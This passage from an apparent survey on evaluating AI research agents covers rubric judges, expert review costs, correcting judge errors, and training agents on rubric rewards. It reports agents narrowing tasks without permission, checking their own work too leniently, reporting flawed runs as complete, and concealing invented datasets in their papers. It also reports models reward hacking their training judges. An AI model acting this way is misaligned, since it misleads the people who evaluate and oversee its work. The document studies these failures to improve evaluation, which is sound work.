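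The judge found the required files or records inadequate in 128 submissions, which could mean that a training log was missing or that the agent had not saved a dated plan before its experiments. Only 83 submissions missed the scientific targets the scientist had set. Someone who graded only those targets might have accepted the other 52, but at least 31 of them failed the integrity check, since only 21 submissions in the whole benchmark passed it.

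A single unmet criterion was enough to reject a submission, so the zero share of valid submissions does not show how much the agents differed. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest agent, met 83.6% of the research criteria and the weakest met 44.3%, yet neither produced a valid submission. If each test required only 90% of its criteria, GPT-6 Astra would pass integrity on 13 of its 15 papers, completeness on eight and sufficiency on four.

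GPT-6 Astra, which ranked first, was also the judge, so its ranking calls for some caution. It graded every submission four times, and a criterion counted as met only if it passed at least three times. In a test on 52 submissions, GPT-6 Astra gave 86.5% of them the same overall grade all four times. Claude Opus 5.5 was more consistent on individual criteria but repeated its overall grade for only 57.7% of submissions, because one changed verdict can decide whether a submission passes. The test measured each judge's consistency, so it doesn't show whether a Claude judge would have ranked the agents in the same order.

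The team also read a sample of 64 traces by hand to find out why the agents fell short. In 58 of them, the agent had checked its own work too leniently. In 34 it had recognized an unmet requirement and continued anyway, and in 21 it had narrowed the task without permission.

In one trace, Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four out of the program that launched the runs. It then wrote a program to check for missing runs, using the launcher's list instead of the original plan. The check reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete, and the agent relied on that result in every later review. A rubric could reveal that four experiments were missing, but reading the trace showed why the agent never noticed.

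### The scientists' own criticisms

To test the rubrics, the *Into the Unknown* team asked the original papers' authors to read follow-up papers by three of the agents, without knowing which agent had written which. The team split these scientists' responses into separate criticisms. For each one, it checked whether any rubric item addressed it and, if so, whether the judge's verdict on that item agreed with the scientist.

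| Question to the scientist | Criticisms | Covered by the rubric | Judge agreed, among those covered | Covered and agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the paper achieve the goal you set? | 41 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| What are its major weaknesses? | 133 | 94% | 83% | 78% |
| How does its quality and impact compare with your paper's? | 73 | 75% | 64% | 48% |

The last column follows from the two before it. Together, the rubric and judge reproduced about 104 of the 133 major weaknesses, but only about 35 of the 73 criticisms of quality and impact. The margins of error are wide, with a 95% confidence interval of 52% to 100% for coverage of quality and impact.

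In one case, the scientist complained that a paper summarized earlier work without explaining how that work motivated the new method. The rubric had two items on this, and the judge marked both as well satisfied because the paper compared its method with several others. The scientist objected that these comparisons did not support the argument, which is much harder to check than whether they exist.

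These scientists read the papers but not the traces, so they could not see when a paper disagreed with its code, which was the most common integrity failure. The study therefore shows how well a rubric predicts a careful reader's judgment of the paper, but not what an expert would find in the full record.

The high agreement on the goal is also weaker evidence than 100% suggests. The scientists helped to write the conditions behind the rubrics, so the study partly measures whether they agreed with themselves. If all 41 items were criticisms, as the team calls them, a judge that failed every submission would have agreed with all of them. The team also did not ask the scientists whether the faults that only the judge found were real.

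### The paper alone, or the paper with its logs and code

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) kept the grader the same and changed what it could read. They studied two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, that run machine-learning experiments and write papers about them. The systems had to classify sequences of coloured shapes according to a hidden rule. The researchers invented the task so that it could not have been in any model's training data.

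The study looked for four flaws: choosing easy or unrepresentative benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, reporting a misleading measure, and choosing which results to report based on their test scores. For each flaw, it collected 200 projects, half with the flaw and half without. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged every project twice, once from the paper alone and once from the paper, logs and code. In the table, "found" is the percentage of projects with the flaw that the judge flagged, and "false alarms" is the percentage without the flaw that it flagged.

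| Flaw | Found, paper alone | Found, with logs and code | False alarms, paper alone | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of benchmark | 67 | 87 | 52 | 42 |
| Leaked test data | 47 | 83 | 56 | 22 |
| Misleading measure | 42 | 76 | 44 | 29 |
| Selective reporting | 32 | 67 | 25 | 27 |
| All four | 47.0 | 78.3 | 44.3 | 30.0 |

The judge's overall accuracy rose from 51.4% with the paper alone, little better than a coin toss, to 74.0%, and its F1 rose from 0.48 to 0.75. In terms of the earlier bound, the information its verdict gave about whether the flaw was present rose from less than 0.001 bits to about 0.18 bits, out of a possible 1.

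Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with AI-generated papers, which seems right. However, their judge would screen submissions poorly. If 100 of 1,000 submitted papers had one of these flaws, it would correctly flag about 78 of them and wrongly flag about 270 of the other 900.

The design probably exaggerates the difference. Leaked test data and misleading measures were rare or absent in the systems' own projects, so the researchers added them by hand. For leaks, they changed the code and then the logs to match, but apparently left the paper as it was, so a judge that saw only the paper had nothing to find. The smallest gain in accuracy, from 57.5% to 72.5%, was for the choice of benchmark, which a paper normally states. The judge also received the logs and code together, so the table doesn't separate their contributions.

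But the systems also hid problems with their data without any help. In another experiment, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so an honest accuracy could hardly exceed 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of its 20 runs. In those runs it had used a reduced or invented dataset, and its papers did not always mention this. Only someone who knew the limit could have spotted these runs from the accuracy alone. Agent Laboratory also invented a dataset in one run and left this out of the paper. It reported an accuracy of 50.4%, so checking the number would not have raised suspicion.

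The improvement fits the results of Fei and colleagues, whose judge missed fewer failures when it could open an agent's files as well as the transcript. It seems at odds with the software study, where Yan and colleagues hid all the raw tool outputs from their largest judge and saw no clear loss. But Yan's judge rated general quality, while Luo's looked for one named flaw and had instructions on where to find it. Extra evidence probably helps most when the judge has been told what to look for.

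### Authors, AI reviewers and logs on the same two papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) combined expert reading, AI review and log analysis. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

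The agent could also send drafts to an AI reviewer that saw only the paper and a conference review form. This reviewer raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers. In a paper about detecting when new data differ from the data a model can handle, the human reviewer objected that the agent had tried a few signals and concluded that none could work. The AI reviewer likewise wrote that the failure of six hand-designed statistics did not rule out others.

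The AI reviewer listed fatal objections among many minor ones without showing which mattered most, and the agent treated them all as about equally important. It is also unclear whether the reviewer could recognize good work, because both papers were bad and it never accepted a draft. A separate AI reviewing tool was more lenient and recommended accepting early versions.

The logs showed how the papers had gone wrong. For one paper, the agent had set aside 42 hours to explore different approaches but settled on one after five hours. It left more than half of its model budget unspent on both papers. When reviews criticized the basis of the work, it narrowed its claims and added caveats instead of starting again. This probably explains why one human reviewer called the writing "dense and heavily hedged". A reader of the paper could not see that the hedging came from a string of rejected drafts.

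These findings are preliminary because they come from only two papers, and because the reviewers had their own answers to the same questions and knew that an AI had written the papers. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, had nearly all of the same problems.

Kirgis and colleagues found no sign in the logs that the agent had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make its conclusions more attractive, and it had dropped several appealing claims when the data did not support them. Yet the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, failed the integrity check on all 15 of its papers in *Into the Unknown*. The two studies used different tasks and agent software, and they also applied different standards. Kirgis and colleagues were looking for deception meant to make the conclusions more attractive, while a single mismatch between paper and code could be enough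 to fail the integrity check.

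## What grading costs and how to spend a fixed budget

Kirgis and colleagues could combine expert reviewers, an AI reviewer and log analysis because they studied only two papers. An evaluator with hundreds of runs usually has to choose between these methods based on what each one costs and what it detects.

### A fixed part and a price per run

The cost of grading n runs has two parts:

total = F + nv

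Grading has a one-time cost, F, for tasks, reference answers, a rubric and tests of the judge, and a cost, v, for each additional run. F is large for exact-match grading and rubrics, while v is large for expert reading.

PaperBench (Starace et al., 2025) estimated v at $66 per submission for its LLM judge and $1,200 for an expert (12 hours at $100 an hour). A 12-hour run by an agent based on o1 cost about $400 in model fees. The run costs the same whichever method grades it, so it can be left out of the comparison for now.

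Writing a rubric took them many tens of hours, but they did not put a price on it. If it takes 40 hours at $100 an hour, F is $4,000. For n submissions, the rubric and judge then cost 4,000 + 66n dollars, and expert readings cost 1,200n dollars. Three submissions cost $4,198 with the rubric and $3,600 with experts, while four cost $4,264 and $4,800, so the rubric is cheaper for four or more submissions.

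Each PaperBench rubric covers only one paper, so every new paper needs its own. At $4,000 each, the 20 rubrics would have cost $80,000. The team ran its agents 646 times, and grading all of those runs with rubrics and a judge would cost about $123,000, including the $80,000 for the rubrics, compared with $775,000 for expert grading.

### What the twelve hours cover

This break-even point has a serious weakness because it counts the $4,000 for writing the rubric only against the judge. The expert's assumed 12 hours were also for grading a submission against the rubric, not for reading a trace without one. A strict comparison would therefore add the $4,000 to both, making the judge cheaper from the first submission.

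The 12-hour figure is also rough, since hand grading took tens of hours in the PaperBench team's trials. An average PaperBench rubric has 416 leaves, so 12 hours would give graders less than two minutes per leaf, although PaperBench allowed up to 15 minutes.

Open reading of a trace could take much less time, perhaps little more than an hour by the earlier estimate. The table shows how the break-even point changes with the assumptions.

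| Rubric | Judge, per submission | Expert, per submission | Rubric is cheaper from |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | $66 | $1,200 (12 hours) | 4th submission |
| $8,000 | $66 | $1,200 (12 hours) | 8th |
| $4,000 | $66 | $2,400 (24 hours) | 2nd |
| $4,000 | $66 | $200 (2 hours) | 30th |
| $4,000 | $66 | $100 (1 hour) | 118th |
| $4,000 | $31 | $100 (1 hour) | 58th |
| $4,000 | $180 | $1,200 (12 hours) | 4th |
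| $4,000 | $180 | $100 (1 hour) | never |

The judge prices of $31 and $180 are based on the token use of PaperBench's judge, about 50 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens per submission. Grading a submission costs $31 at $0.50 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, and $180 at $3 and $15. Rao and Callison-Burch found a similar gap between two newer judges, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 costing five to six times as much as Gemini 3 Flash.

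Grading also costs more with more judges. Rao and Callison-Burch's software makes a separate call for each judge on each criterion, so a panel of three needs three times as many calls as a single judge. By contrast, PaperBench's code-only version reduces the cost of the judge to about $10.

F should also include the cost of testing the judge. If experts grade five submissions by hand at $1,200 each, the test costs $6,000. Spread over 20 papers, this adds $300 per paper, and the break-even point stays at the fourth submission. If the whole cost falls on a single paper, the break-even point moves to the ninth submission.

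### When Ye's objection holds

The cost model supports Ye's case against rubrics in *candid thoughts on ReplicationBench*, at least for the expert readings. If each of the ten authors read one trace from each of three models, each paper's rubric would have been used for only three submissions, too few to make it cheaper than expert reading even if each reading took 12 hours. At one hour each, the 30 readings would cost $3,000 at market rates, compared with about $42,000 for ten rubrics and 30 gradings.

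For larger sets of runs, Ye's team could compare numbers automatically at almost no cost. A rubric could not have saved money there, though it could have added information such as partial credit.

A rubric makes financial sense when a program cannot check the result and each task gets enough submissions to spread the cost of writing the rubric. PaperBench met both conditions, because its papers' contributions did not reduce to a few values a program could check, and the team ran many agents several times on each paper.

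Cheaper rubrics weaken Ye's objection. If a language model drafts the rubric and an expert spends four hours correcting it, F falls to about $400. The rubric is then cheaper than 12-hour readings from the first submission, and cheaper than one-hour readings from the 12th. The evidence is mixed on whether a rubric written this way is good enough.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

Evaluators can have a judge grade every run, have experts grade a sample of the runs, and use the experts' grades to correct the judge's average.

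The simplest correction needs two properties of the judge. Sensitivity is the share of sound runs that it passes, which earlier sections called recall. Specificity is the share of flawed runs that it fails. The judge's passes are a mixture of sound runs it rightly passed and flawed runs it wrongly passed:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

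true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90, and passes 30% of runs. The corrected pass rate is (0.30 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.20/0.75, or about 27%.

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They point out that the same judge can overstate the scores of weak models and understate those of strong ones, because weak models produce more flawed answers that it could pass by mistake and strong models produce more sound answers that it could wrongly reject. The judge in the example above overstates any true rate below 40% and understates any above it.

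A judge's errors can greatly inflate the measured success rate on hard scientific tasks, where most runs fail. If a judge wrongly passes 30% of flawed work, an agent that never succeeds will appear to succeed about 30% of the time. In an example with those numbers, Lee and colleagues say that about 200 expert labels would give a confidence interval shorter than 10 percentage points. Their formula appears to require about 200 sound and 200 flawed examples, so the number of labels needed may be twice as high.

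### Adding the average difference

Another method, prediction-powered inference, does not need the judge's sensitivity or specificity. The judge scores N runs, and experts and the judge both score another m runs chosen at random. The estimate is

mean judge score on the N runs + mean of (expert score − judge score) on the m runs

For example, if the judge passes 30% of 500 runs, and on 100 further runs the judge passes 31 and the experts pass 28, the estimate is 30% + (28% − 31%) = 27%. The method also works for scores on a scale, such as a PaperBench score between 0 and 1.

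If the two sets of runs are independent, the variance of the estimate is

Var(judge score)/N + Var(expert score − judge score)/m

A judge that always scores exactly five points too high does no harm, because a few expert readings are enough to measure the difference and correct for it. With an erratic judge, the difference between its scores and the experts' can vary more than the experts' scores do, and the evaluator would then do better to use the experts' scores alone.

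A tuned version avoids this by giving the judge's scores a weight, usually between 0 and 1. It starts from the experts' mean on the m runs and adds the weight times the difference between the judge's means on the two sets. A weight of 0 ignores the judge's scores, and a weight of 1 gives the formula above. The best weight is the covariance of the experts' and judge's scores divided by the product of (1 + m/N) and the variance of the judge's scores. In the example it is 0.58.

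The table compares the methods when the true rate is 26.7% and the judge has the sensitivity and specificity given above. The evaluator has 500 runs with only the judge's verdict and 100 with both verdicts. The margins are for 95% confidence.

| Method | Margin of error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Judge alone, uncorrected, 500 runs | ±4.0 |
| Experts alone, 100 runs | ±8.7 |
| Correction with sensitivity and specificity | ±9.8 |
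| Prediction-powered estimate | ±7.7 |
| Prediction-powered estimate, tuned | ±6.5 |

The uncorrected judge looks the most precise, but its estimate centres on 30%, and more runs will not move it towards 26.7%. Correcting that estimate with the judge's sensitivity and specificity gives a less precise result than the experts' 100 readings alone, because both properties have to be estimated from those readings and dividing by 0.75 magnifies any error.

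Chen, Lu and colleagues prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) that, for pass/fail verdicts and large samples, the prediction-powered estimate always has a smaller variance than the correction formula. An evaluator with fresh expert labels for the agent being graded should therefore prefer the prediction-powered estimate, ideally in its tuned version.

### Using old labels for a new agent

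A potential advantage of the correction formula is that an evaluator might measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity once and reuse them for every later agent, without needing an expert to read that agent's work.

Lee and colleagues show that this works when agents differ only in how often they succeed. Correcting by an average difference measured earlier would not work in that case, because the judge's error changes with the success rate. The judge in the example scores 3.3 points too high when the true rate is 26.7%, but 5 points too low when it is 60%. Subtracting 3.3 points from the score of the agent with the 60% rate would make the estimate worse.

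But the judge's error rates may also change from one agent to the next. Suppose a new agent has a true success rate of 20% but writes more convincing reports, which lower the judge's specificity from 0.90 to 0.75. The judge will pass 0.20 × 0.85 + 0.80 × 0.25 = 37% of its runs. The formula gives a corrected rate of 36% if it still uses the old specificity, so the new agent appears to beat one with a true rate of 27%.

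Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this kind of reversal in real data. Two language models judged the answers that two others, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, gave on a multiple-choice test. Fiedler measured judging quality as sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. In one comparison, an estimate corrected with the same error rates for both models ranked the worse model higher with high confidence.

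Because the formula divides by this measure, a mismatch in the error rates has a larger effect when the judge is poor. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge separately on each model before sharing error rates between models. This uses some of the labels that sharing was supposed to save.

### How many runs an expert should read

The best split between judge and experts depends on their prices and on how often they disagree. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, assume that the judge scores every run and an expert scores a random share of the same runs. The share that minimizes the variance for a given budget is

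√[(judge's price / expert's price) × D / (V − D)]

where D is the mean squared difference between the two scores and V is the variance of the expert's scores. For pass/fail verdicts, D is simply the share of runs on which they disagree. If D is too close to V, or above it, the expert should score everything.

In the running example, D is 0.113 and V is 0.196. At PaperBench's prices of $66 per judged run and $1,200 per expert reading, the expert should read about 28% of the runs. A budget of $60,000 then pays for 151 judged runs, of which the expert reads 42, and gives a margin of error of ±11.2 points. Spending it all on expert readings pays for 50 and gives ±12.3 points. For the same precision, the mixed design costs 17% less than expert reading alone, or 26% less with tuning.

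This assumes the runs already exist. If the evaluator also has to pay $400 for each one, a run costs $466 before an expert sees it. The best share for the expert rises to 73%, and even at that share the mixed design costs about 2% more than having the expert read every run without a judge, or about 2% less with tuning. A cheap judge saves little when runs are expensive, because the savings depend on having many more runs than the expert can read.

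The same is true when expert reading is cheap. If reading an existing trace takes one hour and costs $100, the mixed design without tuning costs about two-thirds more than expert reading alone.

Evaluators can also make the runs cheaper. *EarlyEval* (2026) trains two classifiers on the past behaviour of other agents on the same benchmark, one to predict success and one to predict failure. It stops a run once either classifier's confidence is high enough. On a benchmark with 16 agents, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.991 with the ranking from complete runs. However, the method needs many traces with known outcomes, more than 21,000 across its benchmarks, and an expert who reads a stopped run sees only unfinished research.

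### Sending the doubtful runs to experts

If the judge is reliable on some runs and close to guessing on others, expert review is more useful on the doubtful runs than on a uniform random sample. Angelopoulos and colleagues raise the chance of expert review in proportion to the judge's expected error. They then divide each difference between expert and judge by the run's chance of selection, which keeps the estimate unbiased. Every run needs some chance of selection, or the expert will never find the errors the judge makes confidently.

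On chatbot comparisons, this method reached a target precision with about 40% of the usual budget. But the expensive rater in that test was a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap one was a smaller model trained to imitate it. Savings were smaller on a question-answering dataset with human labels, partly because the cheap rater's confidence did not predict its errors well.

Evaluators also face a start-up cost, because they have to know the judge's error rate before choosing the split. Angelopoulos and colleagues obtained the expensive label for the first 200 examples when they had no similar dataset to learn from. At PaperBench's price for expert grading, those labels would cost $240,000.

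The budget can also pay for a better judge. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) compares this with correcting a cheap judge for a bias, such as a preference for long texts, when the task is ranking short factual texts. Ranking one set cost about 1.4 cents with the cheap judge and 28 cents with a frontier model. The correction needed 40 labels, which cost 14 cents in total, so it was clearly the better buy. For research agents, the better judge could easily be the better buy, because 40 expert gradings at $1,200 each would cost $48,000.

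That kind of correction can also do harm when the trait it corrects for is related to quality. If better texts really are longer, for example, correcting for length makes the judge's scores a weaker measure of quality. In the study's main simulation, the harm began when the correlation between quality and the trait reached 0.5.

### Why a weak judge saves at most half the labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, ask how much any correction of this kind could save, even with unlimited free verdicts from the judge. For pass/fail verdicts, they prove that no unbiased method can make m expert labels worth more than

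m / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. In the running example ρ² is 0.52, so 100 expert labels can do the work of at most 210. The tuned prediction-powered estimate reaches this limit as the number of judged runs grows.

ρ² provably cannot exceed 0.5 if the judge agrees with experts at least half the time but no more often than the graded model succeeds. In that case, using the judge can at most halve the number of expert labels the evaluator needs.

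A count of errors makes this easier to understand. Suppose an agent does sound work in 80 of 100 runs and the judge agrees with the experts on 80 of the 100. There are 20 flawed runs, and the judge makes 20 mistakes. Everything depends on where those mistakes fall:

| The judge's 20 mistakes | Runs it passes | Value of each expert label |
|---|---|---|
| All on flawed runs | 100 | 1.0 |
| 16 on sound runs, 4 on flawed runs | 68 | 1.36 |
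| All on sound runs | 60 | 1.6 |

In the top row, the judge's verdicts are worthless despite 80% agreement, because it passes everything. Even in the most favourable case, the judge rejects as many sound runs as flawed ones. The value approaches 2 only as the agent's success rate approaches 100%.

Dorner and colleagues checked the limit on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers. The factor was below two in nearly every case, often well below. The main exception came when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Using the probability that the judge gave to an answer, instead of a plain yes or no, raised the factor somewhat, but the results for strong models were much the same.

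The limit does not yet apply to most of the research agents in the earlier sections. ReplicationBench's best published average is 22%, so a judge that is right 83% of the time is far more accurate than the agent. But once agents improve enough to produce sound work in 90% of runs, a judge will have to agree with experts more than 90% of the time to have a chance of exceeding the factor of two.

The limit assumes that judging is about as hard as doing the task, but checking can be much easier, for example when a rubric specifies exactly what to look for. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the agent can raise the factor to four at most. Dorner and colleagues also mention training a specialized judge and sampling separately from easy and hard tasks as ways round the limit. In their tests, though, separate sampling rarely helped by more than a factor of two at the frontier.

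### What agent evaluators do with their expert labels

Recent evaluations of agents often collect the labels that these methods need, but use them only to check the judge. For *ClawTrack* (2026), three experts scored 50 turns from agents' traces on four qualities, using the same rubrics as the judge. The judge's scores correlated at 0.91 with the experts' average. For *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three experts labelled 100 traces from five agent configurations without seeing the judge's verdicts. They had the same information as the judge, so any disagreement reflected a difference in judgement.

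Such a check shows roughly how far to trust the judge. If the labelled runs are a random sample, an evaluator could also use the same labels to publish a corrected score and a margin of error at no extra cost. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) observes that most evaluators either treat the judge's verdicts as true or rely on informal remedies, such as asking the judge several times.

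*Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) trains a small model to decide whether an agent completed its task, and instructs it not to treat the agent's own claims of success as evidence. The probability that the model gives to its one-word verdict serves as a confidence score. An evaluator can use this score to accept the confident verdicts and send the doubtful ones to a person.

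Correcting a judge's average can make it less accurate if the judge's error rates were different on the runs that experts didn't label. In Fei and colleagues' study, a correction using the judge's error rates on the 50 expert-labelled traces would raise its average from 15.9 failure patterns per run to about 18. But the experts counted far fewer on those 50 traces, which might mean that the judge was stricter on the other runs. If so, the correction would make the average worse.

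All these methods also treat the expert as correct. Lee and colleagues assume that experts agree or have settled their differences. If two experts would grade a run differently, the corrected score estimates the score the hired expert would have given, and its margin of error doesn't include the disagreement between experts.

### What a corrected number leaves out

Prediction-powered inference and the correction formula estimate an average, so they do not show which of the judge's verdicts were wrong.

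They also cannot recover the comments experts would have made on unread traces. In the $60,000 example, the experts read 42 of 151 runs. The corrected success rate covers all 151, but a comment like the astronomer's on the missing second curve can exist only if an expert read that trace.

Having experts read a random sample of traces gives the simplest estimate, but suspicious or surprising traces are more likely to produce useful comments. An evaluator can give those traces a higher, known chance of selection and weight the results to correct for it, as Angelopoulos and colleagues do for doubtful verdicts. Alternatively, the evaluator can have experts comment on a few hand-picked traces and leave those out of the estimate.

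## When the grade is used to train the agent

A grading error in an evaluation makes the reported score wrong. If developers train an agent on the same grades, the error also changes how the agent behaves.

The usual training method is reinforcement learning. A model attempts tasks many times, and a grader gives each attempt a score, called the reward. A training program then adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

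Training an agent takes far more grading than evaluating one. Falck and colleagues used their rubrics to train an agent called Faraday. Each training step used eight runs on each of ten tasks, and an LLM judge read every run three times. Training lasted at least 461 steps, or about 37,000 runs and 111,000 readings. An expert who spent an hour on each run would need about 18 working years. At PaperBench's price of $66 per submission, having an LLM judge read each run once would cost $2.4 million.

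Exact-match grading is cheap enough for this many runs, but an agent that nearly always fails learns little from it.

### Four failed runs

Most of the studies below use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). It runs the agent several times on the same task and compares each run with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / group's standard deviation

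A positive advantage makes the choices in that run more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely. Suppose four runs all get the final value wrong but meet different numbers of criteria in a ten-item rubric:

| Run | Exact match | Rubric score | Advantage, exact match | Advantage, rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | −1.34 |
| B | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.45 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.45 |
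| D | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 1.34 |

With exact match, the four runs are tied, so the task has no effect on the agent. With the rubric, training moves the agent towards run D, although D failed too. This is the extra signal Ye had in mind when conceding that training might justify rubrics.

If each of n runs succeeds with probability p, the chance that all of them get the same exact-match reward is pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) calculate that this chance is 43% for eight runs with a 10% success rate. At a 1% success rate it is 92%, and an even chance of at least one success would require 69 runs.

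In one experiment, a small model was trained to rewrite search queries. Its attempts were scored in groups, and a pass/fail reward gave different scores within only 6.5% of the groups. A reward that combined a rubric with a graded measure of the search results did so in 44%, and search quality improved by up to 6.7%. More than half of the groups were still tied, so a finer reward does not guarantee a training signal.

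*Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) offers another remedy besides rubrics. It keeps the right-or-wrong reward but starts the model partway through a correct solution, which makes success more likely. For a research agent, the equivalent would be to supply a correct intermediate value.

A rubric can also create a training signal when the runs are equally good. Suppose four runs each deserve 0.4, but the judge wrongly passes one more criterion in one of them. The rewards are then 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5, and the misgraded run gets an advantage of 1.73, more than run D got for work that was better. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small errors when the runs are nearly equal. This is why Falck and colleagues averaged three readings of each run. A judge without task-specific rubrics needed eight readings to reduce the noise to the same level.

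### What rubric rewards have achieved

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. For each question, a language model turned a reference answer into a short rubric, and GPT-4o-mini used it to grade 16 of the small model's attempts. Compared with training on a judge's overall score from 1 to 10, the best rubric method did up to 31% better on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, and up to 7% better on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

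In a smaller experiment, the team trained on some HealthBench conversations and tested on others:

| Training signal | HealthBench score, % |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4 |
| Judge's overall score | 23.9 |
| Judge's overall score, with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0 |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8 |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9 |

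Most of the improvement over the plain overall score came from giving the judge a reference answer. Turning that answer into a rubric added about four points. GPT-4o-mini also graded the main HealthBench test, so some of the 31% may reflect answers that suited this judge. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is more reliable evidence because the correct choice does not depend on a judge's opinion.

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to search for sources and write long reports, using rubrics that changed during training. A model searched the web and wrote some permanent criteria for each question. After each group of attempts, the model compared the reports and added criteria for new strengths and faults. The program then dropped any added criterion on which all the reports scored the same.

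This training raised the agent's average on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, slightly above OpenAI Deep Research at 64.9. Changing the rubrics added at most about two points over using the initial rubrics alone. Training also worked with a weaker judge. After 1,000 steps, the average was 59.6 when GPT-4.1 models wrote and applied the rubrics, and 58.3 when the small model that the agent had started from did both.

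Agents that other teams had trained mainly on short, checkable answers averaged between 10 and 50 on the same benchmarks. That comparison makes rubrics look better than it should, because the agents started from different models and did not cite sources, and one benchmark heavily rewards citations. None of these studies ran a fair test, which would train one research agent on the same tasks with each kind of reward. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* reports that one team got better results by using exact grading for closed questions and rubrics for open ones than by using either alone.

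Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) came closer to scientific work in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*. They trained a model to write research plans, using goals and ten-item rubrics that another model had extracted from papers. A frozen copy of the model from before this training graded the plans. Machine-learning experts then spent 225 hours comparing plans for 100 goals and preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time. They judged its plans sounder, but more feasible in only 36% of comparisons.

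Faraday, a 27-billion-parameter model that directs GPT-5.5 as a coding tool, also carries out the research. Before training, it was the weakest agent Falck and colleagues tested. After training, it beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 working alone on 60% of 68 tasks from scientific fields it had not trained on. Its average score there was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's.

These scores came from the same kind of judge that had trained Faraday. To check them, the team showed people 41 of Faraday's runs that the judge had rated far above its rivals'. People preferred Faraday to both rivals in 29 of them, which is well above chance, but they disagreed with the judge on more than a quarter of the runs. Because the team chose runs that favoured Faraday, the test doesn't show whether people prefer its work on average.

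### Learning to satisfy the judge

A model in training produces more of whatever raises its reward, including work that only looks good to the judge. Researchers call this reward hacking. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tracked it in *Rubric Dropout* by having a second, stronger judge grade the model every 20 steps on questions outside the training set.

On medical questions, both judges' scores rose until about step 240. The stronger judge's score then fell from its peak of 31%, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. A fixed difference in strictness doesn't explain the split, because the two scores would then have risen together. Some of the fall could still have come from the stronger judge's errors changing as the answers changed.

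*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) examines the criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as met. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, three stronger judges unanimously rejected 39% of these new passes early in training on medical tasks and 65% later. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Both training judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions: they accepted half of a two-part requirement, credited a claim the answer only implied, or accepted something on roughly the right topic.

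A better judge did not solve the whole problem. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, strong judges preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78% when they did not. The trained model's answers were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% depended on avoiding faults or being correct, so a model can earn most of the credit by adding material. Judges without a rubric can also be wrong, but the number of incorrect claims rose during training, which supports their preference.

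*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) examines how such habits start by giving a judge known biases, one at a time. In one experiment, answers earned a bonus if they contained self-praise. Training without the bonus raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with it lowered the score to 36.1. The model generally began exploiting a bias sooner if the favored feature already tended to appear in good answers. In another set of tasks, it began exploiting a preference for certain words around step 116 and a preference for self-praise around step 478. In two of the eight experiments, it never exploited the bias.

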